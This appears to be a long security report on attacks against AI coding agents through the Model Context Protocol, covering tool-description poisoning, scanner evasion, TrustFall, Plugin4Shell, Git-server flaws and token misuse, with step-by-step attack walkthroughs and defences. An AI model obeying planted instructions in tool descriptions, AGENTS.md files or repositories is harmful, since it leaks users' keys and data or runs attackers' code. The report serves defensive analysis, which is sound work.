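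A tool's description can also make the agent use the wrong tool. In one example from *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks the agent to read a file, and the agent instead uses a trusted file-writing tool to alter an SSH key. The researchers call this "implicit" poisoning because the agent never calls the tool with the poisoned description, so monitoring that tool would not reveal the attack.

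Li and colleagues automated the writing of these descriptions. One model proposed wordings, a second judged whether they looked malicious, and a third showed whether they worked. The first model used this feedback to revise the wordings for up to three rounds. The team then tested the resulting descriptions on nine models in 548 cases, running three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

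Success ranged from 7.4% for Qwen3-8b without reasoning to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Handwritten descriptions had reached 48.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo. Turning on reasoning made the Qwen3 models much easier to manipulate, raising the rate for Qwen3-32b from 28.8% to 69.9%. The researchers suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow descriptions better. Their results are mixed, since the much larger Qwen3-235b was less vulnerable than Qwen3-32b both with and without reasoning.

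Newer models aren't necessarily safer than GPT-3.5-turbo, o1-mini and GPT-4o, although the results for those three may well be out of date. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the logging attack succeeded every time against GPT-5 on GitHub tasks, compared with 62.64% of the time against the older GPT-4o. They also reproduced the attack in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those checks used one configuration of each product and don't provide a success rate for either model.

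### Registries, pinned versions and fresh approval

Developers often have little help in deciding which servers to trust. Li and colleagues note that MCP has no common process for vetting servers on public marketplaces. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told readers to run code directly from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

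A registry that verifies publishers can expose an impostor. `postmark-mcp` used Postmark's name, but checking with the company would have shown that the package wasn't theirs. An organisation can go further by using an allowlist to limit employees to reviewed servers. But neither measure catches a trusted publisher who later turns malicious, unless someone also reviews each update.

Pinning a package means installing one fixed version until somebody deliberately changes it. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would not have received the line of code that copied its emails, but one that first installed the package a few days later could have pinned the malicious version. Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to keep reviewing new versions.

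Pinning the server's version would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the server's code could switch descriptions without an update. Invariant Labs therefore recommends pinning the description as well. The application saves a hash of the description, a short value that changes if the text does, and compares it with a newly calculated hash before using the tool. If the two differ, the application can block the tool and ask the user to approve the new description.

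Asking users to approve a changed tool description again works only if they can see the whole description and recognise what is wrong with it. A harmless rewording triggers the same prompt as an attack, so users of servers that change often may stop reading the prompts. The fingerprint also covers only the description. A remote server's operator can start copying data without changing the description, and users cannot pin the server's code to a known version because it runs on someone else's machine.

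| Measure | Hostile description from the start | Description changed after approval | Server code that copies data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry or allowlist | Helps if someone reviews the text | Helps only if the review is repeated | Exposes impostors, but not a trusted publisher's bad update |
| Pinned package version | No protection | No protection if the code can switch texts | Keeps out a later malicious version of a local server |
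| Fresh approval after a change | No protection | Works if the user spots the problem | No protection |
| Signed description | No protection against the signer | Stops changes by anyone except the signer | No protection |
| Scanning descriptions | Catches obvious cases | Catches obvious cases if the scan is repeated | No protection |

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets an application check who approved a piece of text and whether anyone has altered it since. Huang and colleagues propose that servers sign their tool definitions. This would stop an attacker who broke into a marketplace from replacing a legitimate server's descriptions, unless the attacker also had the signing key. But a signature doesn't show that a description is harmless, because the author of a hostile description can sign it too. For example, phanpak could have signed version 1.0.16.

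Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, a broader extension to the protocol. Trusted authorities would issue certificates stating which capabilities each server may use, and every message would carry a code proving which server sent it. A company would prove its identity by showing it controls its web domain, while an open-source developer could use an account on npm or a similar service. Phanpak could not have passed the domain check as Postmark, but had a real npm account and might have passed the account check.

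AttestMCP also requires the user's permission before data moves from one server to another. In 847 test scenarios with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the extension cut the overall attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. For attacks that spread between servers, the rate fell from 61.3% to 8.7%.

The experiments did not test signed descriptions, because the attacks came through documents, tool results and "sampling", a feature that lets a server ask the application's model to generate text. Maloyan and Namiot did not try attacks designed to defeat AttestMCP, and they assumed that users would read each permission request carefully. All three models are now old.

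It is also unclear how much useful work the protection prevents. In a separate comparison, blocking all data flow between servers held attacks to the same 8.7% success rate, but agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks, down from 94.2%. Asking the user each time, which is supposed to be AttestMCP's default, left attack success at 31.7% and task completion at 87.4%. The paper doesn't explain why the default's result in the final test matches that of the stricter setting, so a company may not be able to reduce attack success to 8.7% without losing much useful work.

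### Why scanners struggle with descriptions

A scanner can easily flag a calculator whose description mentions private keys. Carefully worded malicious descriptions are harder to detect, because legitimate descriptions also include instructions on when to call a tool and what to do first. Hu and colleagues found that one detector, DataSentinel, flagged none of their 100 poisoned descriptions. Another flagged 91 of them, but also 136 of 159 harmless descriptions. A company using the second detector as a filter would have to reject most ordinary tools or ignore most of its warnings.

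The same team asked GPT-4o to review the descriptions, and it marked only 11% of the poisoned ones as unsafe. Attackers can also test their wording against a scanner and revise it before publishing. AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, detected as few as 0.3% of the descriptions that Li and colleagues refined this way. A second detection method caught between 22% and 31%.

Poor detection also makes it hard to know how common poisoned servers are. According to Huang and colleagues, a study by Hasan and colleagues reported tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. Any automated count like this could include harmless instructions and miss well-disguised attacks.

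Hu and colleagues recommend that the application also check what the agent is about to do, for example by requiring separate permission when a call would send one server's data to another. Such a check doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. It would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, though, because the user meant to give that server the emails it copied.

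## How do flaws in MCP software and configuration files let attackers in?

An attacker may be able to use planted text to exploit a bug in a legitimate MCP server, without having to persuade a developer to install a malicious one. Attackers can also use the configuration files that tell an agent which programs to start. These files are often in the project folder, so a developer who downloads a stranger's code may also download the stranger's settings.

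### Three flaws in Anthropic's Git server

Git is the program most developers use to track changes to their code, and Anthropic maintains an official MCP server for it called `mcp-server-git`. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, a company that sells controls for AI agents, describes three flaws in that server.

Two of the Git server's flaws were missing path checks. A user could start the server with a setting that restricted it to one repository, but the server didn't check the path in each tool call against that setting (CVE-2025-68145), so an agent could open any repository on the machine. The tool for creating repositories didn't check paths either (CVE-2025-68143), so it could turn any folder into a repository, including the one that holds the user's SSH keys. The agent could then use ordinary Git commands to read the files in that folder into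 the model's input. To steal the keys, an attacker would still need a way to send them out, because the Git server didn't provide one.

The third flaw (CVE-2025-68144) was an unchecked argument. When the agent requested a comparison between two versions of the code, the server passed the model's text to Git's command line. Git treats text that begins with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the result to a file. So a comparison request could overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine, usually leaving it empty because the comparison had no output. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the fixed version rejects arguments that begin with a dash and checks that the rest refer to real versions.

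Programmers have known about both kinds of bug for decades. With an MCP server, though, the model supplies the inputs, and a stranger's README or bug report can influence the model. The attacker doesn't need to contact the server directly, so running it only on the developer's own machine doesn't prevent the attack.

Cyata also found a way to run code by combining the Git server with a second server that writes files. A repository's settings can name a command for Git to run whenever someone adds a file. An attacker could plant text that gets the agent to create a repository with the Git server, write those settings with the other server, and then add a file, which would make Git run the attacker's command. Neither server had a tool for running commands, so someone reviewing them separately could easily have approved both. Anthropic's own Filesystem server could write the settings, and so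 could the tools built into editors such as Cursor, although Cyata notes that some of these routes have since become more restricted.

Cyata's claim that the flaws worked on any configuration out of the box is fair for reading and overwriting files, but running code required the second tool, and every version of the attack required the model to follow the planted text. The combination also gives an attacker little extra against an agent that can already run shell commands without asking. It matters more for a chat application with no shell, or for a developer who reviews each shell command but automatically allows calls to Anthropic's own MCP servers.

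Anthropic took almost six months to fix the flaws. Cyata reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and the next day Anthropic classed the report as merely informative. Anthropic reopened the case in July after Cyata showed that an attacker could overwrite files and run code. It accepted the report in September and committed a fix on 17 December. The official record lists the fixed version as 2025.12.17, but Cyata lists it as 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer minimum.

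Severity scores are a poor guide to how urgent this update was. The Hacker News (2026) lists the argument flaw as high severity (8.1) under version 3 of the CVSS scale but medium (6.4) under version 4. Both scores are for the flaw alone and can't account for which other servers an agent has.

### What a count of exposed servers proves

Some flaws let an attacker bypass the model. MCP Inspector, the official tool for testing MCP servers, starts a server on the developer's machine and shows its responses in a browser. Before version 0.14.1, it did not check who sent requests to start a program (CVE-2025-49596), so a malicious web page open in the developer's browser could make it run commands.

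Servers that anyone can reach over the internet are a related worry. Censys, which indexes internet-connected systems, counted 12,520 exposed MCP services in April 2026. These services answer requests from outside, but the count doesn't show whether strangers can use their tools, whether they contain bugs, or whether they hold anything private. Companies put remote MCP servers on the internet on purpose, and a server that requires a login before it lists its tools may be safe. The NSA found that many implementations had no authentication, so some of the 12,520 are probably unsafe, but we can't tell from that finding how many.

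The count also leaves out a large part of the problem, because an internet scan can't find servers inside company networks or local servers that exchange messages only through standard input and output. Developers normally run Anthropic's Git server locally in this way, so a scan would have missed its vulnerable copies.

### The dispute over local servers

An application starts a local MCP server by running a command from its configuration. The official SDKs run whatever command the application gives them. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this a critical flaw in the design of MCP. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* explains that the SDK starts the program before checking whether it responds as an MCP server. A command unrelated to MCP will therefore run before it causes an error.

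This is harmless if the developer wrote the command, but in OX's examples someone else could supply it. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, lets users configure MCP servers through a web interface. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow on the public internet and showed that an attacker could take one over without logging in. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, an attacker could run a command by planting text, without any action by the user. OX also ran commands on six companies' live services.

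OX, an Israeli application security company, published these findings on 15 April 2026, according to SoftwareSeni. It asked Anthropic to change the protocol or the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic has said on the record is "expected". OX also attributes to Anthropic a longer reply, quoted by flyingpenguin, that the design "does represent a secure default". After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy to advise caution with such servers, but it didn't change the code.

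Other companies responded similarly. LangChain, which makes a widely used library for AI applications, said application developers must check untrusted input. Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. Cursor said users must approve any edit to the file that lists their MCP servers.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a developer's own machine. The SDK can't start a local server without running a program, and a developer who installs a server has chosen to run it. The security company ARMO says this is no more dangerous than installing an npm package, in a reply to OX that appears in Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*.

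But that defence requires a person to see the command and agree to it. The owners of the exposed LangFlow copies never agreed to a stranger's command, and Windsurf's users had no chance to refuse. Checking the input is also harder than Anthropic's answer implies. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but OX got past the filter in one step because one of the permitted programs, `npx`, can run other commands.

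The Flowise result also weakens the case for OX's proposal to add a list of permitted commands to the official SDKs. The list would have to include `npx`, which can run almost anything, or block the many ordinary MCP servers that need it. OX's proposal to start servers only from a fixed manifest looks stronger, because text from a web form or a hijacked agent could no longer become a command.

Application developers can fix the problem without a change to MCP. OX's table of ten affected products lists LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched. It lists six others, including Windsurf, only as "reported", which suggests that relying on each developer to fix the problem is slow. OX argues convincingly that safer defaults in the SDKs would protect users of products whose developers do nothing. Its claim that the protocol itself is broken is weaker, because the same SDK is safe in an application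 that never accepts commands from outsiders.

The figure of 200,000 servers has much less support than the individual cases. OX found 7,374 vulnerable public servers using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected systems. VentureBeat reports that OX extrapolated the 200,000 from these, which assumes about 27 servers for each one it found. OX doesn't explain the ratio in its announcement, where it gives the figure as "up to 200,000". VentureBeat's headline omits the "up to".

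It is also unclear what OX counts as a vulnerable "server", since the weakness is in the application that starts the server. A local server that a developer starts with a fixed command is not open to this attack. The 150 million downloads in OX's title are not a count of victims either. OX's evidence therefore supports the claim that a number of named products have serious flaws and several thousand installations are exposed, but not that 200,000 servers are open to takeover.

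### Trusting a folder with one keypress

Many projects include settings for coding agents so that everyone on a team has the same tools. A file called `.mcp.json` lists the project's MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published in May 2026, shows how a stranger can use this file to attack a developer who runs Claude Code:

1. The attacker publishes a repository whose `.mcp.json` lists a server with an ordinary name, such as "linter". A second file, `.claude/settings.json`, approves the server in advance.
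2. The developer downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code asks whether this is a project the developer created or trusts. The answer "Yes, I trust this folder" is already selected.
4. The developer presses Enter, and Claude Code runs the attacker's command.

The command runs with the developer's full permissions, so it can read SSH keys, cloud credentials and the code of other projects. It runs before the model does anything, so a model that is better at spotting planted instructions would not stop it. The attacker can also put the whole program inside `.mcp.json`, leaving no separate script for a scanner to find.

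Adversa, which sells security for AI systems, got the same result with Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All of them preselect the option to trust the folder, but their prompts differ. Gemini CLI names each server that will start, Cursor warns about MCP without listing the servers, and Claude Code and Copilot CLI don't mention MCP or the servers. Claude Code used to warn that `.mcp.json` could run code and let the user trust the folder with MCP switched off, but version 2.1 removed both the warning and that option.

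Anthropic declined to treat TrustFall as a vulnerability, saying that a user who trusts a folder consents to all of the project's settings. On that view, a flaw counts as a vulnerability only if it lets a project act before the user answers the trust prompt or bypass the prompt. Adversa compares TrustFall with three earlier cases that Anthropic did fix.

| Case | What a project's settings could do | Anthropic's response |
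|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start MCP servers before the user had answered the trust prompt | Fixed in 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Redirect the agent's traffic with Anthropic to an attacker | Fixed in 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | Skip the trust prompt | Fixed in 2.1.53 |
| TrustFall | Start MCP servers without a further question once the user trusts the folder | Declined |

Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but argues that users aren't giving informed consent. According to the prompt, Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", but the server can reach the whole machine. Claude Code is stricter if a project contains a setting that turns off its approval prompts, and shows a red warning with "No, exit" already selected. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an additional layer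 of defence. Even so, pressing Enter at a prompt that doesn't mention the server is weak evidence that the user consented to run it.

Adversa's other main proposal is for Claude Code to ignore any approval that comes from a file inside the project. This would help everyone, whereas better wording would help only users who read it. A developer can get much the same effect now with Claude Code's managed settings, which are outside the project and override the project's own settings. The managed settings can switch off automatic approval of a project's servers and allow only servers on a list. In a build pipeline no prompt appears, which is why Claude Code Action needed the separate fix for CVE-2026-47751.

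Adversa tested the other three agents after Anthropic replied. Because all four products shared the convention, Adversa decided not to report it to each vendor. Developers who use any of the four should read a project's agent settings before starting the agent in it.

### Changes after the developer has approved

Reading the settings once may not be enough. Security researcher Kev Breen found that an approval can remain in effect after the command it covers has changed. An attacker who can change a shared project could add a harmless server, wait for the team to approve it, and then replace the command in a later update. The WhatsApp demonstration did the same with a tool's description. Pinning the command by its hash, as Invariant Labs recommends for descriptions, would prevent this.

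An attacker can also have the agent create the settings. Many coding agents read `AGENTS.md`, a text file of instructions from a project's maintainers. In October 2026 Forever Security reported a case in which a planted `AGENTS.md` file was used to register an MCP server. The file can't start a program by itself, so the agent has to follow its instructions. A developer who had checked the repository for MCP settings beforehand would have found nothing suspicious unless they also read `AGENTS.md`. Vendors can't tell their models to ignore the file, because following it is part of the agent's job.

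Adversa describes two other ways to avoid a check of the project's settings. In SymJack, after the user has trusted the folder, what looks like an ordinary file copy changes the agent's settings. The copy does this by going through a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location. In DeepJack, the victim clicks a link that opens Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server. The command it shows is so long that the dangerous part scrolls out of view.

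NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from writing to its own configuration. That should stop both SymJack and attacks in which an instruction in `AGENTS.md` tells the agent to add a server. It wouldn't stop DeepJack, because Cursor itself makes the change once the user approves it.

### Plugin4Shell: a pinned version that nobody checked

Developers can also add plugins to their coding agents from marketplaces. Plugins run with the developer's permissions, so many marketplaces review a plugin and then pin it to the version they reviewed. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't check whether they had received the pinned version. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace.

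The marketplace identifies the version by its commit hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates for each saved state of the code. Git also has branches, named lines of work that can change over time. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that some hosting services allow a branch name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a branch and a commit match the same string, Git uses the branch. An attacker who controls the plugin's repository can therefore name a branch after the reviewed commit's hash, put different code in it and make it the default. The agent requests the reviewed version but installs the attacker's code, then reports that the pinned version is installed.

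Gemini CLI has a different version of the flaw. It downloads the right commit, then refers to it by a temporary name, `FETCH_HEAD`. If the repository's default branch has the same name, Gemini CLI installs that branch instead of the reviewed code. Both versions need the same small fix, which is to compare the installed commit with the pinned one and stop if they differ.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moves its pin to a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step without asking the user. The attacker must control the plugin's repository, either by publishing a useful plugin and making it malicious later or by taking over someone else's.

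AIR cites its earlier research as evidence that this is realistic. It had spread a test add-on to more than 26,000 agents, and separately found 925 add-ons that had been hijacked from their maintainers and were in use by 134,000 agents. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that AIR also had working exploits of Plugin4Shell against all four products. These findings are good evidence that each step works, but the 134,000 agents are not victims of Plugin4Shell. AIR's claim that the flaw affects "millions of agents" appears to refer to agents with the faulty software, a much larger group than those using a plugin whose repository an attacker controls.

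Whether this attack works also depends on where the plugin's code is stored. GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, while Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this restriction in its response, and that AIR objected because Copilot also supports plugins from other hosts. So Copilot users are protected against this attack if they install plugins only from GitHub, but not if they use other hosts.

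AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June 2026. According to Help Net Security, Claude Code has had the fix since version 2.1.179 and Codex since version 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by 21 September, so limiting it to plugins hosted on GitHub was the best available protection. This limit doesn't protect Gemini CLI, because GitHub's restriction doesn't cover the name `FETCH_HEAD`. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and won't fix it. It advises users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent without this pinning system.

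## Whose credentials does the agent use, and what do they permit?

A hijacked agent acts with credentials that a developer has already given it. The service it connects to checks only the credential, so the credential's permissions set the upper limit on what the agent can do through that service.

### Five kinds of credential

Many agents use the developer's own logins, such as the token that `gh` stores. By default that token can read and write every repository the developer can.

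A developer can also create a key on the service and put it in the agent's configuration. GitHub calls this kind of key a personal access token.

OAuth, the standard behind most "Allow this app to access your account?" pages, lets users connect an application without copying keys by hand. When the user approves the request, the application receives an access token with limited permissions, which usually expires within minutes or hours. The application often also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again.

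Cloud platforms let a person or program take on a role, a named set of permissions, for a limited time. An administrator can also give the agent its own account, such as a GitHub App, so that it doesn't act as the developer.

| Credential | Lifetime | Scope | How to revoke it | Can logs tell the agent from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's stored `gh` login | No fixed end | Every repository the developer can reach | Withdraw it in GitHub's settings; `gh auth logout` only deletes the local copy | No |
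| Key in a configuration file | Until its expiry date, if it has one, or until someone deletes it | Fixed when the developer creates it | Delete the key, which also stops anything else that uses it | Only if the agent has a key to itself |
| OAuth token | Usually minutes or hours, but often renewable | What the user approved | Withdraw the application's access | They can show the application, but not whether a person or the model chose the action |
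| AWS role session | 15 minutes to 12 hours | The role's permissions, which the caller can narrow further | Block all sessions that began before a set time, or wait for expiry | Yes, if the agent has its own role or session name |
| Agent's own account | Until someone disables the account; its tokens can be short-lived | Whatever an administrator assigns | Disable the account, which leaves the developer's access alone | Yes, but someone must separately record who assigned the task |

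Giving a token a short lifetime limits what a thief can do with a copy. It does much less against a hijacked agent, which acts while the token is valid and can often renew it. Narrow scope helps in both cases. Giving the agent its own account makes an investigation easier, but if people with different permissions share the agent, it becomes a confused deputy, meaning that someone can use it to do things their own permissions don't allow.

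### Why local servers rely on stored keys

MCP's login rules apply only to servers that a client reaches over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a local server should instead take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings that the application passes to a program when starting it. Those settings often come from a text file.

GitHub advises users of its local server to keep the token in a separate file, exclude that file from the repository, and refer to the token by name in the agent's configuration. But some applications, including the code editor Windsurf, require the token itself in the configuration file. Invariant Labs' poisoned calculator tried to steal this kind of configuration file.

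About 30% of the servers in the census by Zhao and colleagues need a token. This is only a rough guide to how common static keys are, because it counts servers rather than installations and doesn't show how long the tokens last or what they permit. GitHub recommends using a different token for each project, granting only the necessary permissions and replacing tokens regularly.

### How a remote server issues and checks a token

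Suppose a developer connects an agent to a remote ticket tracker for the first time:

1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document about its login arrangements. It can also name the scope the client needs, such as permission to read tickets.
2. The document identifies the authorisation server, the system that logs users in and issues tokens. The tracker's owner may run it, or a separate login company may.
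3. The client opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server. Its request names the application, the scope, and the MCP server that will receive the token.
4. The developer logs in and approves the request. The browser returns a one-time code to the client.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It has to prove that it began the login in step 3, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
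6. The client sends the token with every request. The server checks that the token is still valid, that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server, and that its scope covers the request.

Tokens come in several formats. The contents of one might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maria",
  "client_id": "https://agent.example/client.json",
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
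  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The token's `sub` field identifies the developer, `client_id` identifies the application, and `aud` (for audience) identifies the server that may accept the token. Without an audience check, a malicious MCP server could use the token it receives at another server that trusts the same login system. With the check, the second server rejects the token because `aud` contains the tracker's address rather than its own. This protection depends on the authorisation server supporting it, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes.

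If the agent later tries to close a ticket, the server can reject the request and identify the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token, which gives the developer another chance to see what the agent is requesting. That request should also include the old scopes, so a connection tends to accumulate permissions.

The agent in the GitHub demonstration of May 2025 would have passed every check in this process, because it was using access its user had granted.

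### Four ways the checks fail

MCP's security guidance describes several mistakes that undo these protections. One affects proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to another company's service. The other company's login system sees the proxy as a single application, however many clients use it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this:

1. A developer approves the proxy in the normal way. The login system saves a cookie in the browser to record the approval.
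2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and gives an address they control for receiving codes.
3. The attacker sends the developer a link that starts a login for this new client.
4. The developer clicks it. The login system finds the cookie, recognises the proxy and skips the consent page.
5. The proxy sends a code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges it for a token and can now use the service as the developer.

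The proxy is a confused deputy because it uses an approval meant for one client on behalf of another. The attack requires only a click and doesn't depend on a language model. To prevent it, the proxy has to show its own consent page for each new client before it contacts the other company.

In token passthrough, an MCP server accepts a token without checking that the token was issued for it, then forwards the token to the service behind it. This can bypass limits the MCP server was supposed to enforce, and the service's logs may attribute the request to the wrong program. It also lets someone with a stolen token reach the service through the MCP server, which should have rejected it. MCP forbids token passthrough and requires a server to obtain a separate token for any other service it calls.

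Session hijacking affects versions of MCP from before July 2026, in which a server could give each client a session ID. If the server treated that ID as proof of identity, anyone who obtained it could act as the user. Where several copies of a server shared a queue of messages, an attacker could also use the ID to place hostile text in the queue, and the victim's client would receive it as the server's reply. MCP's rules prohibited using sessions for authentication, but some implementations did so anyway. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the official Python SDK matched requests to sessions by ID alone, so one logged-in user could take over another's session.

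Agents often get too much access because a server lists every permission it supports. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the list is supposed to contain only the minimum needed for basic use, and a client is supposed to request everything on it if the server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs. A client that follows the protocol can therefore end up with administrator rights if the server's author included them in the list. MCP recommends starting with low-risk read permissions and adding others when the user first needs them.

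The first three mistakes are in the server's code, where developers can rarely see them, but excessive scope is often visible on the consent page. Excessive scope is also the mistake that matters most once planted text has fooled the agent, because a correctly issued token with broad permissions passes all the other checks.

### What changed in July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server therefore can't rely on an earlier login check tied to a session ID. Requests over the web also include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can allow a tool that reads tickets and block one that deletes them without interpreting the rest of the message.

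Several other changes bring MCP closer to ordinary OAuth practice. A client may deal with dozens of authorisation servers, and an attacker who controls one could trick the client into sending it an authorisation code issued by another. If a response includes the authorisation server's name, the client must now check that it matches the server it meant to use. Servers are only advised to include their names, so the client can't make this check when the name is missing. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* notes that tokens issued for one named server, which the audience check relies on, have been mandatory since June 2025.

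The revision also discourages the automatic registration that the proxy attack uses. Its preferred replacement identifies an application by a web address that the application's maker controls. When an agent runs on a developer's own machine, this address doesn't prove that a request came from that agent. A malicious program on the same machine can give a well-known agent's web address, show the user that agent's name, and collect the authorization code when the user approves.

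Companies can also manage access centrally, as when an administrator authorises Claude connectors for a whole organisation. The extension behind this, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS. The administrator approves a server in the company's identity provider, the system through which staff log in. At login, the employee's client receives a signed statement of identity, which it exchanges for an access token. Supporting clients include Claude Code and Visual Studio Code, and supporting servers include Figma and Linear, according to Model Context Protocol. Atlassian, whose support was in private beta, still issues its own tokens with their own scopes.

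This gives a security team one record of who has access and one place to withdraw it. It can also stop an employee from connecting a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But it removes the consent page, where a developer might have noticed that an agent was requesting too much access. If the administrator approves a broad scope, everyone in the relevant group gets it.

Authorisation is still optional in MCP. The July revision specifies more precisely what a server with a login must do, but a server that accepts requests from anyone also conforms to it.

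### Is a state handle a credential?

A server without sessions can keep track of work in progress by creating a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, and returning it in a tool result. The model then includes the handle in later calls. Because the handle is ordinary text in the conversation, it may also appear in chat logs and in instructions to other agents.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that "a handle planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential". MCP's guidance contradicts this for any server that has a login, which must verify every request and must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. The server should also store the handle with the user's identity, taken from the token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. Similarly, knowing the number of a private GitHub pull request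 doesn't let a stranger read it.

Kale is right about servers without a login, where, as Alexander acknowledges, anyone with the handle can access whatever it refers to. Alexander recommends handles with a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of randomness, so that nobody can guess them. Kale's claim is also true of a server whose programmers ignore the rule, and the protocol can't detect that because it doesn't distinguish handles from other text.

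The old session IDs had the same weakness, as the flaw in the Python SDK shows, so the revision only made an existing problem more visible. The number of servers that have to change may also be small. Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, in which 90% made no use of the session ID in their own code and only 2.5% used it to store application state.

Checking who presents a handle doesn't stop an attacker who has hijacked the developer's agent. The attacker doesn't need to steal the handle, because the agent can present it with the developer's valid token and pass the check.

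### The NSA's criticisms, and GitHub's "blanket access"

The NSA's May 2026 guidance criticises the November 2025 version of MCP for giving components no way to exchange role-based permissions when they connect, so a company can't easily verify the boundaries between services. The NSA also warns that a client may freely share one server's information with another server. MCP sets no mandatory rules for expiring, replacing or revoking tokens, which the NSA says could let an attacker reuse a stolen one.

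The current text partly addresses the complaint about tokens. Authorisation servers must replace refresh tokens for applications that can't store a secret securely, such as programs on a user's computer. Short-lived access tokens are still only recommended, and the authorisation rules include no procedure for revoking a token early. The audience check stops one server from reusing another's token, but it doesn't prevent information from passing between servers, because the agent can still copy text from one server's result into a call to the other.

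Citing the demonstration by Invariant Labs, the NSA also says that users grant GitHub's MCP server "blanket access" and that its tools may then read and write across public and private repositories. That description fits a common set-up. Both the usual `gh` login and GitHub's older "classic" tokens use a permission called `repo`, which covers every repository the user can reach. GitHub says the server's tools for repositories, issues and pull requests are also on by default.

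The NSA's claim is wrong about what the server requires. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which let the user select individual repositories and choose read or write access for each kind of content. GitHub (2026) explains that with such a token the server still shows all its tools, but GitHub enforces the token's permissions, so an agent that tries to open a private repository the user did not select gets an error. The NSA also attributes the leak to malicious or compromised tools, but in the demonstration GitHub's tools worked normally and planted text misled the agent.

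Users can limit the server in other ways. A read-only mode removes the tools that change anything. GitHub (2025) describes a user who needs only two tools, for reading files and pull requests, but would otherwise have to load 27. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide* shows how to exclude individual tools, such as the one for merging pull requests. A "lockdown" mode hides text in public repositories written by people who can't push code there, which would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the agent.

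These settings restrict the server's tools but not the token. Read-only mode would have stopped Claude from opening the pull request that leaked the private data. Claude could still have read the private repositories, and an agent with another way to send data out could have leaked their contents. An agent that can run commands and read its own configuration file can also take the token and contact GitHub without the MCP server. The fine-grained token is therefore the stronger protection, and the server's settings are a useful addition.

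### The permissions needed to fix ticket 42

Ticket 42 from earlier, about a login page that stays blank after a password reset, shows how much access a developer's usual credentials add. Suppose the ticket is an issue in a company's public repository, and the company also has private repositories and runs the product on AWS. The developer has logged in with `gh`, and their AWS credentials have PowerUserAccess, a ready-made policy that permits nearly everything except managing users and their permissions.

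| Step | What the step needs | What the usual credentials permit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Read issues in one repository | Read, edit and close issues in every repository the developer can manage |
| Read the code | Read files in one repository | Read every private repository the developer can |
| Submit a fix | Push a branch and open a pull request in one repository | Push code and merge pull requests wherever the developer can |
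| Look for the error | Read the login service's log | Read or delete almost any log, file or database in the AWS account |

The `gh` login also lets the agent publish gists, short files that anyone with the address can read. A hijacked agent could use a gist to leak whatever it had found.

For the GitHub steps, the developer can create a fine-grained token for this one repository, with read access to issues and write access to code and pull requests, and set it to expire the next day. For the log, an administrator can create an AWS role with a policy such as this:

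```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "logs:FilterLogEvents",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/prod/login:*"
    }
  ]
}
```

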